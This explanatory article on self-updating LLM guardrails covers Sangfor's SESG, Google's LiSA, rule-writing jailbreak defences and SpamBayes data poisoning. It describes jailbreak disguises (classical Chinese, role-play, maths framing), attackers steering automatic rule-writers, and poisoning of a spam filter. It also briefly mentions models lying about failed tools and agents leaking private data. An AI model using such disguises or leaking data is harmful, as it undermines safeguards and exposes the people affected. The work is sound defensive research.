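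Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that defines "familiar" removed most of the false alarms without reducing average recall. Developers who review what their guardrail flags can therefore correct a whole class of mistakes with a few examples. But they have to notice that the flagged conversations are harmless, and add examples again for each new unfamiliar language or file format.

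The improvement in recall was also uneven. Mahalanobis distance raised recall on jailbreaks from 46.3% to 64.7%, which supports Yang and colleagues' choice of target. Recall rose only from 0% to 1.8% for conversations in which the model wrote insecure code, and from 0.6% to 2.7% for lies about missing or failed tools. Feng and colleagues included insecure code as an especially unfamiliar case, so the detector may not flag a failure as unfamiliar even when it looks very different to a person.

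Training on more kinds of failure was an unreliable alternative. Feng and colleagues trained guardrails on six of the seven failures and tested them on the one left out. To separate the effect of variety from that of similarity between failures, they compared what each guardrail caught with the combined catches of guardrails each trained on only one of the six. Variety helped considerably with scheming and hidden tool use, but made little difference for most of the others.

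## Sangfor's self-updating guardrail: learning from threats that passed in production

In August 2026, the security and cloud company Sangfor described Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), a system that has updated its commercial guardrail since April 2026. Unlike AdaptiveGuard, which learns only from inputs that look strange, SESG can learn about harms phrased in ordinary language, because people decide what the guardrail should learn next.

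The evidence comes from Sangfor's evaluation of its own product. Its *Press Media Kit 2026* (2026) describes Sangfor as a listed company in Shenzhen with more than 100,000 customers across all its products. Sangfor has released nine of its test sets, so outsiders can run other guardrails on them, but they can't check how SESG performs on customers' traffic.

The guardrail is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, built on the open model Qwen3. Its first version, from March 2026, learned from about 200,000 records in Chinese and English. Sangfor's blue team (the staff who defend its systems) created most of these to meet customers' requirements, and the rest came from public benchmarks.

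### From live traffic to a confirmed threat

SESG looks for two kinds of failure in the guardrail's traffic. One is a jailbreak in an unfamiliar form, such as a harmful request rewritten in classical Chinese. The other is a harm that the training data didn't cover, such as coaching people to gamble, which the guardrail can miss even when the request is worded plainly.

To find candidates, SESG gives requests a novelty score based on their nearest neighbours, the most similar examples already on record. If $f(x)$ is a list of numbers representing a request and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the recorded examples, the simplest score of this kind is

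$$d(x)=\min_i \lVert f(x)-f(x_i)\rVert.$$

SESG groups similar novel requests and forwards only clusters of at least 30. One odd request may be a joke or a typing error, but 30 similar ones suggest that people are using the guarded model in a new way.

AdaptiveGuard also measures distance, but from the average of each class. Suppose the recorded harmless requests form two groups, at −5 and 5 on some feature. A new request at 0 matches their average, although the nearest recorded example is 5 away. A nearest-neighbour score can therefore pick out an ordinary-looking request on a subject the records don't cover.

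Most new subjects are harmless, though. A cluster might come from a news story or from a new customer in an unusual business, so the blue team has to confirm each threat before SESG acts on it. The team describes how the threat works, what does and doesn't count as an example, and what a successful attack looks like, and provides at least 30 real examples. This takes about two hours.

In the gambling case, a request counts as harmful if it helps or encourages people to gamble. Asking which betting system is more scientific for a dice game counts, but discussing gambling as a social problem doesn't, even if it uses many of the same words.

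The guardrail's ten broad categories of harm follow the content rules of the place where it operates. They include violence and fraud, but also subversion of state power and damage to the nation's reputation. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on the basic safety of generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. A high score therefore means that the guardrail enforces its customers' rules well, but people elsewhere might not want all of those rules.

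### Turning 30 examples into about 4,000

A group of language models then writes about 4,000 training examples, pairing harmful texts with harmless ones that resemble them. For a new jailbreak, the models rewrite a selection of plainly stated requests in the jailbreak's form, drawing on a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless requests. The classical Chinese rewrites changed the language style, replaced explicit terms with allusions and sometimes added a literary setting.

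The harmless requests go through the same rewriting, a safeguard that Yang and colleagues' experiment lacked. Half-archaic wording therefore appears in both harmful and harmless requests, and the guardrail has to learn to tell them apart by what the user is asking for.

For a new category of harm, the models write undisguised examples about the confirmed subject. One territorial example is a question about hot pot that assumes the Chinese city of Chongqing belongs to South Korea. A harmless counterpart mentions a Chinese product on display in South Africa and gets the geography right.

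Another language model then checks the labels. Sangfor found that a model asked only whether a text is harmful tends to give a betting guide and an anti-gambling warning the same label. SESG therefore turns the blue team's description into two sets of instructions, one for finding innocent texts among those labelled harmful and one for finding disguised harm among those labelled harmless. SESG also checks whether the batch covers the relevant categories.

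But both the writers and the judge follow the blue team's description, so if the team draws the line in the wrong place, the judge will approve the mislabelled examples.

### Training towards the deployed model's errors

The guardrail already handles many of the new examples correctly, so training on all of them wastes effort. SESG shows each example $c$ to the deployed guardrail eight times, with some randomness in its answers. It counts the wrong verdicts, $e(c)$, and averages the guardrail's confidence in its verdicts, $\bar p(c)$. An example is hard if

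$$e(c)\ge 1 \quad\text{or}\quad \bar p(c)\le 0.8.$$

SESG keeps every hard example. If it kept nothing else, though, the new data would be lopsided. A guardrail that lets gambling requests through finds mostly harmful examples hard, and training on those alone could make it block too much. SESG therefore adds some easy examples. For each label $y$, with $H_y$ hard and $E_y$ easy examples, it keeps

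$$H_y+\min(\rho_y H_y,\;E_y),$$

where $\rho_y$ is 0.5 for the label that the guardrail handles better and 0.25 for the other.

Sangfor tested this rule against three alternatives on gambling. The table shows the results as counts, converted from Sangfor's percentages, for a test set of 357 harmful and 399 harmless requests. The numbers of training examples with each label were calculated from the formula and Sangfor's totals.

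| New training data | Harmful examples | Harmless examples | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first version) | – | – | 205 | 71 |
| Hard examples only | 1,520 | 560 | 36 | 35 |
| Both rates reversed | 2,280 | 700 | 12 | 32 |
| SESG's rule | 1,900 | 840 | 4 | 6 |
| All 4,000 examples | not reported | not reported | 11 | 8 |

Leaving out the easy examples made both kinds of error more common. Reversing the rates caught most of the harm but blocked five times as many harmless requests as SESG's rule. Each row gives a single result, so chance may explain some of the differences.

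SESG's rule did only slightly better than training on everything, and in a similar test on role-play jailbreaks their F1 scores were almost the same (98.44% and 98.46%). The main benefit of basing training on the guardrail's errors is therefore a smaller training set, with 2,740 new examples instead of 4,000 for gambling. Every later round trains on this data again, so those rounds also have less data to process.

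### Deploy, repair or start again

In each round, Sangfor trains a new guardrail from the base model on all the data kept so far. This takes more computation than AdaptiveGuard's small updates, but Sangfor can discard a bad version without its mistakes carrying over into the next one. Including the old data also helps each new guardrail retain what earlier versions learned.

SESG then tests the new version. If its F1 score on the new threat is below 90%, the models write a new batch of training data. If it is at least 95%, and no score on an earlier threat has fallen by more than five points, the new version can replace the old one. Otherwise, SESG tries to repair the new version with reinforcement learning. The guardrail classifies each example several times and earns a reward for correct verdicts, with a larger penalty for missing harm than for blocking something harmless. If the round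 fails a second time, SESG hands the threat to the blue team.

The guardrail needed repair in two of the six rounds that Sangfor documents. Its score rose from 92.65% to 96.65% on classical Chinese and from 93.46% to 98.44% on role-play. The role-play repair also raised the score on every earlier threat. But the score fell from 73.19% to 68.67% on requests disguised as mathematics, which the guardrail had not yet trained on, so training on known threats evidently doesn't always help with new ones.

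The five-point limit compares each version only with the one before it, so small losses could build up over many rounds without stopping a release. So far they haven't, and the classical Chinese score fell only from 96.65% just after its own round to 96.24% five rounds later. The rule also sets no limit on false alarms in ordinary traffic. Sangfor checks public benchmarks and mentions a release review, but doesn't report how often new versions block harmless requests across its customers.

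### Two opposite mistakes

On the gambling test, the first version caught 42.58% of the harmful requests (its recall) and had an F1 score of 52.42%. Three rounds on other threats raised its F1 only to 59.97%. After the gambling round, it missed four of 357 harmful requests, a recall of 98.88%, and its F1 was 98.61%.

In the role-play test, by contrast, nearly all of the improvement came from blocking fewer harmless requests. The first version blocked 430 of the 643 harmless requests (66.87%), such as one for a speech by an ancient Roman fire chief, and the updated version blocked 11. The number of harmful requests caught, out of 1,260, rose only from 1,227 to 1,231.

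SESG could correct this because it tested the deployed guardrail on both harmful and harmless role-play. About two thirds of the hard examples in that round were harmless, calculated as in the table above. A developer who collected only missed attacks would have trained the guardrail on more harmful role-play, which might have made it block even more.

Sangfor chose many of the harmless test requests from those the guardrail had wrongly flagged, so the 66.87% is not the rate at which it blocked harmless role-play in everyday use. Sangfor also says the harmful requests had got past the guardrail, but that can't be entirely accurate, since the first version catches 97% of the role-play attacks.

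### Six rounds in production

Sangfor documents six rounds between April and June 2026, each prompted by a threat that got past the version in use at the time. The table gives F1 scores in percent and includes scores for AdaptiveGuard, which Sangfor ran on the same threats.

| Threat | First version | Just before its own round | Just after its own round | After all six rounds | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
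| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.68 | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 | 93.59 |
| False claims about territory | 21.56 | 24.62 | 98.98 | 99.12 | 18.80 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 70.00 | 99.21 | 99.22 | 70.05 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 59.97 | 98.61 | 98.20 | 86.35 |
| Role-play | 84.13 | 87.33 | 98.44 | 97.87 | 94.49 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 57.95 | 68.67 | 97.00 | 97.00 | 92.52 |

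Each round solved its target problem but helped much less with later ones. For instance, Sangfor's guardrail was still bad at recognising gambling after learning about territory and dangerous advice.

A test on published attacks suggests that the guardrail learned more than the style of Sangfor's own traffic. Sangfor used three academic attack methods that resemble its classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical threats, and the final version had F1 scores of 94.03%, 97.08% and 92.36%. These test sets contain only harmful requests, so precision is always 100% and a recall of $r$ gives an F1 of $2r/(1+r)$. The final version therefore caught about 89%, 94% and 86% of the attacks, compared with about 60%, 70% and 56% for the first version, though it still missed about one in seven of the mathematical attacks.

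General performance stayed roughly the same. On six public benchmarks in Chinese and English, the final version scored between 0.2 points lower and 3.0 points higher than the first version.

A normal round takes about 16 hours: two for the blue team's work, five to write the examples, three to check and select them, and six to train. Repair adds about eight hours. The blue team's previous method, which involved labelling data by hand and retraining several times, took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Sangfor says the new method saves roughly 80% of that time, but its figures imply a saving of anywhere from 40% to just over 80%.

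SESG handled 14 of the 15 threats that needed an update over those two months. Before SESG, the blue team could handle at most three or four a month. SESG failed on one attack, which was in a language with little training data. The models that write SESG's examples are weak in such languages, so two attempts failed and the blue team took over. Sangfor publishes detailed results for only six of the 14 successes.

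The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, because customers rarely send longer conversations. The results therefore provide little evidence about attacks spread over many turns, or about agents whose harm appears only over a series of actions. The traffic is also largely in Chinese.

### How AdaptiveGuard did on the same threats

AdaptiveGuard did well on the three disguised attacks, with F1 scores two to five points below those of Sangfor's final version. It beat Sangfor's guardrail on role-play, one of the published attack sets, scoring 98.85% against 97.08%. But it scored only 18.80% on false claims about territory, which means it caught between 10% and 20% of the harmful requests.

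AdaptiveGuard's detector never flagged the territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice. The harmful texts in both cases are calm, ordinary sentences. One is advice to turn on an extractor fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas, and a harmless counterpart is advice to open the windows and leave. AdaptiveGuard scored 70.05% on safety advice, below the 82% it would have scored by blocking every request in that test.

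Gambling fits this pattern less well. It was also a new category in plain language, but the detector flagged some of it, and AdaptiveGuard reached 86.35%. Some new harms evidently involve vocabulary unusual enough for the detector to flag.

Sangfor's comparison partly favors AdaptiveGuard. AdaptiveGuard's detector responded to four of the threats and flagged only 20% to 60% of their examples, but Sangfor let AdaptiveGuard train on the whole batch that SESG had written. Its scores on those four threats therefore reflect how well it learns from SESG's data. Its detector found nothing for the other two threats, and the scores there reflect that failure. AdaptiveGuard might well have learned from the territorial examples too if Sangfor had supplied them anyway.

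Sangfor also tested eight guardrails that don't update themselves. None scored above 28% on the territorial claims. Sangfor treats this as evidence of a blind spot, but a false statement about which country owns a city breaks Sangfor's rules and may not break the ones those guardrails were trained to enforce. Their lower scores on classical Chinese attacks or dangerous safety advice are better evidence of a weakness.

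### What live traffic contributed

Language models wrote nearly all the new training text. A batch of 4,000 examples was based on 30 real ones, so less than 1% of the material came directly from observed failures. A language model could have written the gambling examples before launch if asked, but Sangfor learned from live traffic that it needed them.

A larger model would not have fixed this. Sangfor trained three other base models, with two to eight billion parameters, on the original data without the six new threats. They scored between 17% and 20% on territorial claims, slightly below the first version's 22%. The larger models couldn't learn the rule because the original data didn't contain it. After the same six rounds, all three scored above 98%.

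SESG's synthetic data worked much better than most of the synthetic data in OpenAI's 2022 experiment. One likely reason is that Sangfor's models had real examples of the failure and a precise description of the boundary. OpenAI's approach was closer to SESG when it fixed false alarms about demographic groups, because people had first found a specific error.

Sangfor collected new jailbreaks from production, preprints, online forums and its own red-team exercises. A new way to disguise a harmful request often becomes public before customers start using it, and anyone can test it on a guardrail. New categories of harm are harder to collect this way, since people who ask for gambling tips, for example, aren't trying to get past the guardrail and have no technique to publish.

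The need for 30 examples matters when traffic is the only source. The calculation for rapid response assumed that a developer could act on the first detected success. If SESG needs 30 and a monitor notices a fraction $d$ of the successes, about $30/d$ harmful requests get through before the update begins. Suppose the hypothetical service misses 20 harmful requests a day, all of one kind. A monitor that notices 5% of them would take 30 days to collect 30 examples, and about 600 requests would get through. Updating in 16 hours instead of 90 would then prevent about 60 more from getting through.

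On a service with a hundred times as many misses, the 30 examples would arrive within about seven hours. About 600 requests would still get through first, but the faster update would prevent more than 6,000. SESG's speed is therefore most valuable to a company that can pool traffic from many customers. Its published times of 16 to 24 hours don't include the wait for enough examples.

Some failures would never form a cluster. For example, the request in the opening section to forward a confidential customer file looks like many permitted requests, so it would have close neighbours and a low novelty score.

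### Why people still confirm each threat

Sangfor could save two more hours per round by letting SESG confirm its own discoveries, but the company keeps the human check to filter out bad examples and make it harder for attackers to plant false ones.

Piet and colleagues showed that a detector can sometimes stay up to date without new human labels. They used human labels only from the first month, then retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts, treating each as correct. At a fixed false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, matching the result of retraining with human labels for every prompt. It worked because the jailbreaks in their data changed slowly, so each week's detector could still recognise most of the next week's attacks. The method fails when an attack is completely new, because the detector labels it harmless and then learns from that mistake.

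Piet and colleagues built a second system to catch such attacks. It separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, combines the jailbreak with other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. The system found some attacks that the retrained detector had missed. But it couldn't have discovered Sangfor's gambling problem, because that involved no jailbreak and the system tests only harms already on its list. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible threats for human analysts, since it raises too many false alarms to retrain a detector automatically.

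Changes in traffic as a whole can also trigger an alarm. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, added small probes to a safety classifier to estimate how likely each of its verdicts was to break the operator's policy. A sustained rise in doubtful verdicts sets off an alarm. The operator then labels fresh examples and retrains the probes, and retrains the classifier itself only if that fails. Updating the probes was enough in 79 of 100 simulated episodes, so SESG's full retraining may often be unnecessary.

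But the median alarm came only when the new kind of request made up 11.5% of traffic. On a service with a million requests a day, that would be 115,000 requests, while SESG can start with 30. An alarm for the whole stream is better suited to detecting a broad change in how people use a service than a rare new threat.

Uber puts its main human check at the other end of the process. According to *Persona Guardrail*, each of its AI agents has written lists of what it should and shouldn't handle, and Uber corrects most mistakes by editing the lists. A stronger model judges samples of live traffic without seeing the guardrail's verdicts. People then review the cases where the two disagree, and some where they agree. Software can propose changes to the lists, but a person must approve each new version before it goes live. Uber first runs the new version silently beside the old one, then lets it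 block a limited share of requests.

The lists of permitted tasks can also stop harms that nobody has thought of. In Uber's tests on mostly synthetic messages, a list of forbidden requests caught 14.5% of the requests outside an agent's job. A list of permitted requests caught 83.3%, and 93.5% after the developers revised it based on its mistakes. An AI travel agent with such a list could refuse to give gambling advice without having seen an example. This approach is much harder to use for a general chatbot, because almost any harmless subject is part of its job.

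Uber also limits how many examples can come from any one source, so that a single person can't dominate the sample used to revise the lists.

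## LiSA: learning local rules from users' reports of mistakes

Only people who know the local rules can recognize some mistakes, such as forwarding a customer file covered by a confidentiality agreement. In May 2026, researchers at Google described LiSA (Lifelong Safety Adaptation), a guardrail that turns such users' reports of its mistakes into written rules for later decisions. Unlike Sangfor's guardrail, it learns without retraining.

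Agents often share too much even when nobody attacks them. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks, such as sending a colleague the office-supply items from a shopping list that also contained personal items. Twelve agents leaked something inappropriate in more than half of the tasks. Goel and Gurevych had searched for tasks likely to cause leaks, so the rates in normal use are probably lower. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, which suggests that better general judgement can prevent many leaks without local knowledge.

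Better judgement isn't enough when an AI agent lacks the relevant facts. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an insurance agent who asks an AI agent to send a client's insurance details to a coworker. Whether this is appropriate depends on details the request leaves out, such as the coworker's assigned work. LiSA's developers tested it partly on ambiguous cases from this paper.

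### From reports to rules

LiSA's base guardrail is a language model whose weights stay fixed. At the end of each day, a stronger model reads the mistakes users reported, along with the corrected verdicts, and writes up to three broad policies. One of these policies allows people in confidential roles to share public information, such as event schedules, as long as they disclose nothing protected. LiSA then merges policies with similar meanings.

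A broad policy works badly where similar cases have different correct answers. Suppose a group of similar requests makes up 10% of traffic, and the guardrail should allow 70% of them. If it has to treat them all alike, it does best by allowing them all, and it is then wrong about 3% of all traffic. In general, if group $z$ makes up a share $P(z)$ of traffic and the guardrail should refuse a fraction $\eta(z)$ of it, narrower rules can reduce the overall error rate by at most

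$$P(z)\,\min\{\eta(z),\,1-\eta(z)\}.$$

This is zero when every case in the group has the same answer. LiSA therefore sorts the reported cases into groups by meaning and writes local rules only for groups that contain both answers.

A fixed template generates these rules by listing details that differ between the acceptable and unacceptable cases. In one group of cases, someone told others which events a man called Ben had attended. The acceptable cases tended to involve public lectures, and the unacceptable ones involved fringe groups with radical beliefs. The rule also listed that one speaker "expressed concern" while another "shared her growing fears", which is probably a coincidence of wording.

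When a new request arrives, LiSA retrieves up to two local rules and two broad policies that resemble it. The guardrail checks whether each one applies before giving its verdict. If LiSA finds nothing suitable, the base guardrail decides alone.

### How much evidence a policy needs

A policy based on one report may be a bad generalisation, so LiSA tests the evidence for each broad policy before using it. Let $\theta$ be the chance that the policy's recommendation is correct in a case where it applies. LiSA starts by treating every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is a Beta(1,1) distribution. If $s$ cases then support the policy and $c$ contradict it, Bayes' rule gives

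$$p(\theta\mid s,c)\;\propto\;\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{c},$$

which is a Beta$(1+s,\,1+c)$ distribution. LiSA scores the policy by the 5% quantile of this distribution, the value $L$ for which

$$P(\theta<L\mid s,c)=0.05.$$

With no contradictions, the density is $(s+1)\theta^s$. The probability that $\theta$ is below $L$ is then $L^{s+1}$, so

$$L=0.05^{1/(s+1)}.$$

A policy with no contradicting cases scores 0.22 if it has one supporting case and 0.76 if it has ten. LiSA uses a policy only if its score is at least 0.55.

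| Supporting cases | Contradicting cases | Simple accuracy | 5% quantile | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 86% | 0.53 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.57 | Yes |

LiSA's developers prove an upper bound on the expected error rate of any policy that passes, but at these settings the bound is as high as 50%. The typical policy should do much better. For example, a policy with five supporting cases and no contradictions has an expected error rate of one in seven.

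This caution makes LiSA slow to learn from a single serious mistake. Suppose someone reports that the agent forwarded the confidential customer file. The agent could forward the same file again the next day, because one report isn't enough to support a broad policy, and a local rule needs a similar reported case with the opposite answer. LiSA can show the guardrail similar past cases, but only if it has also retrieved a usable rule or policy.

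In practice a policy can pass sooner, because LiSA starts each new policy with the counts from the whole day's reports. If users report eight mistakes in a day and seven are wrong refusals, every new policy that recommends allowing something starts with seven supporting cases and one contradiction. Such a policy passes at once, even if only one report concerned its subject.

LiSA also adds up the counts when it merges policies, so one report can count several times. The policy on public information ended with 170 supporting cases and two contradictions. Each privacy simulation had only 500 cases, and only mistakes led to reports, so 170 separate reports would mean the guardrail got at least a third of the cases wrong. Repeated counting seems more likely. The formula treats every count as separate evidence, so repeated counting gives policies more confidence than the reports justify.

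### Results with simulated users

LiSA's developers simulated users' reports with labelled cases from three benchmarks. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ test whether sharing information is appropriate, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent's task is harmful. The original ConFaide, from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), ranges from simple questions about how sensitive information is to social situations that require reasoning about what other people know.

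The guardrail judged 50 or 60 cases a day for five to ten days. Each evening, LiSA received the correct answer for every case the guardrail got wrong. The developers then tested the guardrail on cases from different underlying scenarios.

LiSA's developers compared it with three other kinds of memory. The guardrail from *AGrail* (2025) keeps a list of safety checks and updates it from experience. Synapse retrieves similar past cases, and ReasoningBank retrieves general lessons written from past cases. The developers had to adapt Synapse and ReasoningBank, which were designed for agents doing long tasks. ReasoningBank normally learns from successes too, but the simulated reports contained only failures, so its score may understate what the full system can do.

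The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for allowing and refusing, in percent. The scores come from the final day, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail, and are averaged over the three benchmarks and five runs. For the last two columns, the developers randomly reversed some of the reported answers.

| Method | What it keeps | All reports correct | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
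|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base guardrail | Nothing | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| AGrail | A checklist | 85.7 | 84.6 | 83.2 |
| Synapse | Past cases | 89.1 | 87.8 | 86.3 |
| ReasoningBank | Broad policies | 93.6 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| LiSA | Broad policies and local rules | 96.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 |

When the reports were correct, most of the improvement came from broad policies, which ReasoningBank also had. Removing LiSA's local rules lowered its score from 96.2% to 93.1%. Removing the evidence test lowered it only to 95.9% but made the results vary more from run to run. LiSA also scored highest on all three benchmarks when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the guardrail.

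Giving the small guardrail a memory gave a better trade-off between speed and accuracy than replacing it with a larger model. Writing the policies takes about 2,700 tokens per report, but LiSA does this outside live requests. The policies depend heavily on the model that writes them. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them in the main experiment. When Flash-Lite wrote them instead, LiSA's score fell to 91.5%, below ReasoningBank's score with policies written by Pro.

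These benchmarks don't test whether LiSA can learn a particular organisation's norms, because each has a single set of answers for everyone. LiSA learned one policy against refusing harmless sharing just because the person also has a sensitive secret in the background. This helps in scenarios written around secrets, but it isn't a local norm. A better test would give the same requests to two simulated companies with conflicting rules and check whether LiSA learned both sets.

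### Honest mistakes in reports

Reversed reports hurt ReasoningBank more than Synapse. A mislabelled case in Synapse's memory affects only similar requests, whereas ReasoningBank can turn such a case into a policy that affects many others. With 20% of reports reversed, LiSA scored 85.4% without its evidence test, 88.3% when it judged policies by simple accuracy, and 91.7% with the Beta quantile.

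But reversing labels is an odd way to simulate mistaken users. There are only two possible labels, and the simulated reports cover only cases the guardrail got wrong, so reversing the correct label gives the guardrail's original verdict. In effect, a user complains about a refusal and then says the guardrail was right to refuse.

A more realistic mistake is a complaint about a correct decision. For example, an employee who doesn't know about the confidentiality agreement might complain that the guardrail blocked a file. The experiment includes no such complaints, but they could outnumber the valid ones. Suppose a guardrail correctly refuses 1,000 requests and wrongly refuses 100. If users complain about a tenth of the correct refusals and half of the wrong ones, the operator receives 100 mistaken complaints and 50 valid ones.

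Local rules are especially vulnerable to such mistakes because LiSA doesn't apply the evidence test to them. A group needs only one case with each answer to produce a pair of rules, so a single false report can create a pair.

### Who notices a mistake

As with missed attacks, people are less likely to notice a leak than a wrongly blocked request. The sender may see nothing wrong with the message, the recipient may have no reason to complain, and the person whose information leaked may never find out. In the simulation, though, LiSA learned about every leak and every wrongly blocked request.

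People can miss a leak even when they read the message. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), 300 people each wrote a message or post and then compared it with an AI agent's version. The researchers chose six scenarios in which the agent had revealed sensitive information, such as a job candidate's past trauma. They didn't mention privacy until participants had made their choice, and 48% preferred the agent's version or liked both equally. Harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% in the participants' own drafts to between 38.4% and 55.0% in the versions they accepted, depending on how one counts those who liked both.

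Participants rated the harm of each disclosure after Zhang and colleagues pointed it out. Many had therefore accepted leaks that they considered harmful once they noticed them. This suggests that even the sender is an unreliable source of reports, though the study doesn't measure how often users report leaks. Some of the leaks also harmed other people, who weren't there to object.

This bias can defeat LiSA's evidence test. Suppose a policy allows staff to share client details with colleagues. Among 100 relevant mistakes, 50 are wrong refusals, which support the policy, and 50 are leaks, which contradict it. If users report half of each kind, the policy has 25 supporting cases and 25 contradictions. Its score is about 0.39, so LiSA doesn't use it. If users report half of the wrong refusals but only 2% of the leaks, the policy has 25 supporting cases and one contradiction. Its score is 0.84,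 so LiSA uses it with confidence.

More reports at the same rates would make this worse. The Beta quantile corrects for having few reports, but not for bias in which mistakes get reported. Random label errors partly cancel out, but unreported leaks all push the guardrail towards allowing more.

LiSA lets operators set a higher threshold for policies that allow actions than for those that refuse them. Its developers did not show that this reliably controls the two kinds of error. In the example above, the threshold would have to exceed 0.84. Operators could instead look for the missing reports, for instance by asking the people whose data an agent handles to review samples of what it shared.

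### Rules written from a model's own verdicts

Other systems also write rules during use but let a language model, not users, decide what counts as a failure. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, November 2025) describes one that protects a model with no safety training. GPT-4o judges each answer. If it finds harm, GPT-4 Turbo writes a rule to block future requests that either match a text pattern or closely resemble the one that got through.

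In the first version, 45.58% of 520 harmful requests succeeded, compared with only 0.27% in a revised version. The main change was that GPT-4o now checked each answer before the user received it, and Slater acknowledges that this check accounts for most of the low success rate. The rules stopped about as many requests in both versions, 283 in the first and an average of 278 in the revised one.

The rules check a request in about 15 milliseconds, while the judge takes about a second. They also generalise to some extent. Slater let the system learn from half of the harmful requests and then froze its 159 rules, which blocked 68.5% of the other half and 2.3% of harmless requests. Both halves came from AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the test provides little evidence about disguised attacks.

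Text patterns did most of the blocking, but they can easily be too broad. One rule, which looks for a word such as "teach" followed shortly by "children" and then by "gun", would also block a request for advice on teaching children gun safety. The system wrongly blocked 5% of harmless requests when it used only text patterns and none when it used only similarity tests, but with similarity tests alone the rules stopped only 36 attacks instead of 279.

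*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) bases its rules on how an attack disguises a harmful request instead of on the request's subject. After an attack succeeds, a language model describes the disguise, such as a story told by characters within another story, and writes a rule to refuse requests that use it for harm. For each new request, the framework identifies the disguise and retrieves up to two matching rules. Like LiSA, it works without access to the guarded model's weights.

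Attack success rates, which had ranged from 5.1% to 58.0% across four kinds of attack and three models, fell to at most 3.5%. But Hu and Hooi tested each kind of attack separately, in a stream of requests that all used the same technique, so one good rule could cover most of the stream. On the one model where they compared the two, AegisLLM, a defence that keeps no memory between requests, did nearly as well. It let through 2.0% of attacks on average, compared with 1.6% for the system with learned rules.

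On harmless requests with alarming words, the refusal rate rose from 3.6% with an empty memory to 9.6% after the system had learned from all four kinds of attack. This contradicts the abstract, which states that the growing memory doesn't increase wrong refusals. Hu and Hooi blame the step that identifies disguises, which mistakes phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks. But with an empty memory, that step had no rules to trigger, so its mistakes caused no wrong refusals. The system also has no way to remove outdated rules or resolve conflicts between rules.

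Automatic judges can find mistakes before users report them, but like the judges that label generated attacks, they miss harm that depends on facts they don't have. Hu and Hooi's system also never writes a rule for a request unless it detects a disguise in it, even if the answer is harmful.

An automatic judge also lets attackers influence the rules without filing a report. Slater warns that they could write prompts designed to make the system produce overly broad rules that block legitimate users. An operator can review the rules and switch them off, but Slater did not test how well the system would withstand such an attack.

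## Spam filters: what happens when attackers supply the feedback

A guardrail that learns from its users can also learn from people who want it to fail. Spam filters have had this problem for much longer, because email services train them on messages that users report as "spam" or "not spam". Planting false or misleading examples in a system's training data is called data poisoning.

### How a spam filter learns from reported mail

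SpamBayes, an open-source filter, gives every word a score between 0 and 1 based on how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose the word $w$ appears in a share $r_S(w)$ of the spam messages in the training set and a share $r_H(w)$ of the legitimate ones. The raw score is

$$P_S(w)=\frac{r_S(w)}{r_S(w)+r_H(w)}.$$

If the training set is half spam, this is simply the share of messages containing the word that were spam. To avoid judging a word on one or two messages, SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare words towards a starting value $x$:

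$$f(w)=\frac{s\,x+N(w)\,P_S(w)}{s+N(w)}.$$

Here $N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word, and $s$ sets the strength of the pull. SpamBayes then combines the scores of up to 150 words in a new message, choosing those furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. By default, it labels the message as spam if the combined score is above 0.9, as legitimate if it is 0.15 or less, and as "unsure" otherwise.

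In this example, SpamBayes has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, with $x=0.5$ and $s=1$. An attacker then sends 101 messages that each contain all three words in the table, and SpamBayes learns from them as spam.

| Legitimate messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
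| 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The attacker controls only 1% of the training messages, but the effect on each word depends on how many other messages contain it. The attacker's 101 messages hardly affect the common word, but they far outnumber the ten legitimate messages that contain the rarest word. The word in the middle row used to be good evidence that a message was legitimate, but SpamBayes now ignores it.

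### Poisoning SpamBayes

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested an attack meant to make SpamBayes block so much legitimate mail that people would stop using it. With control of 1% of the training messages, the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

The attack required no false reports. The messages really were spam, so anyone checking the labels would have approved them. But they were so long that when they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the genuine mail. A simple length check could have caught this version of the attack.

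Another attack was meant to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who used 300 attack messages and guessed only 30% of the words in the target changed how the filter classified 12 of 20 targets.

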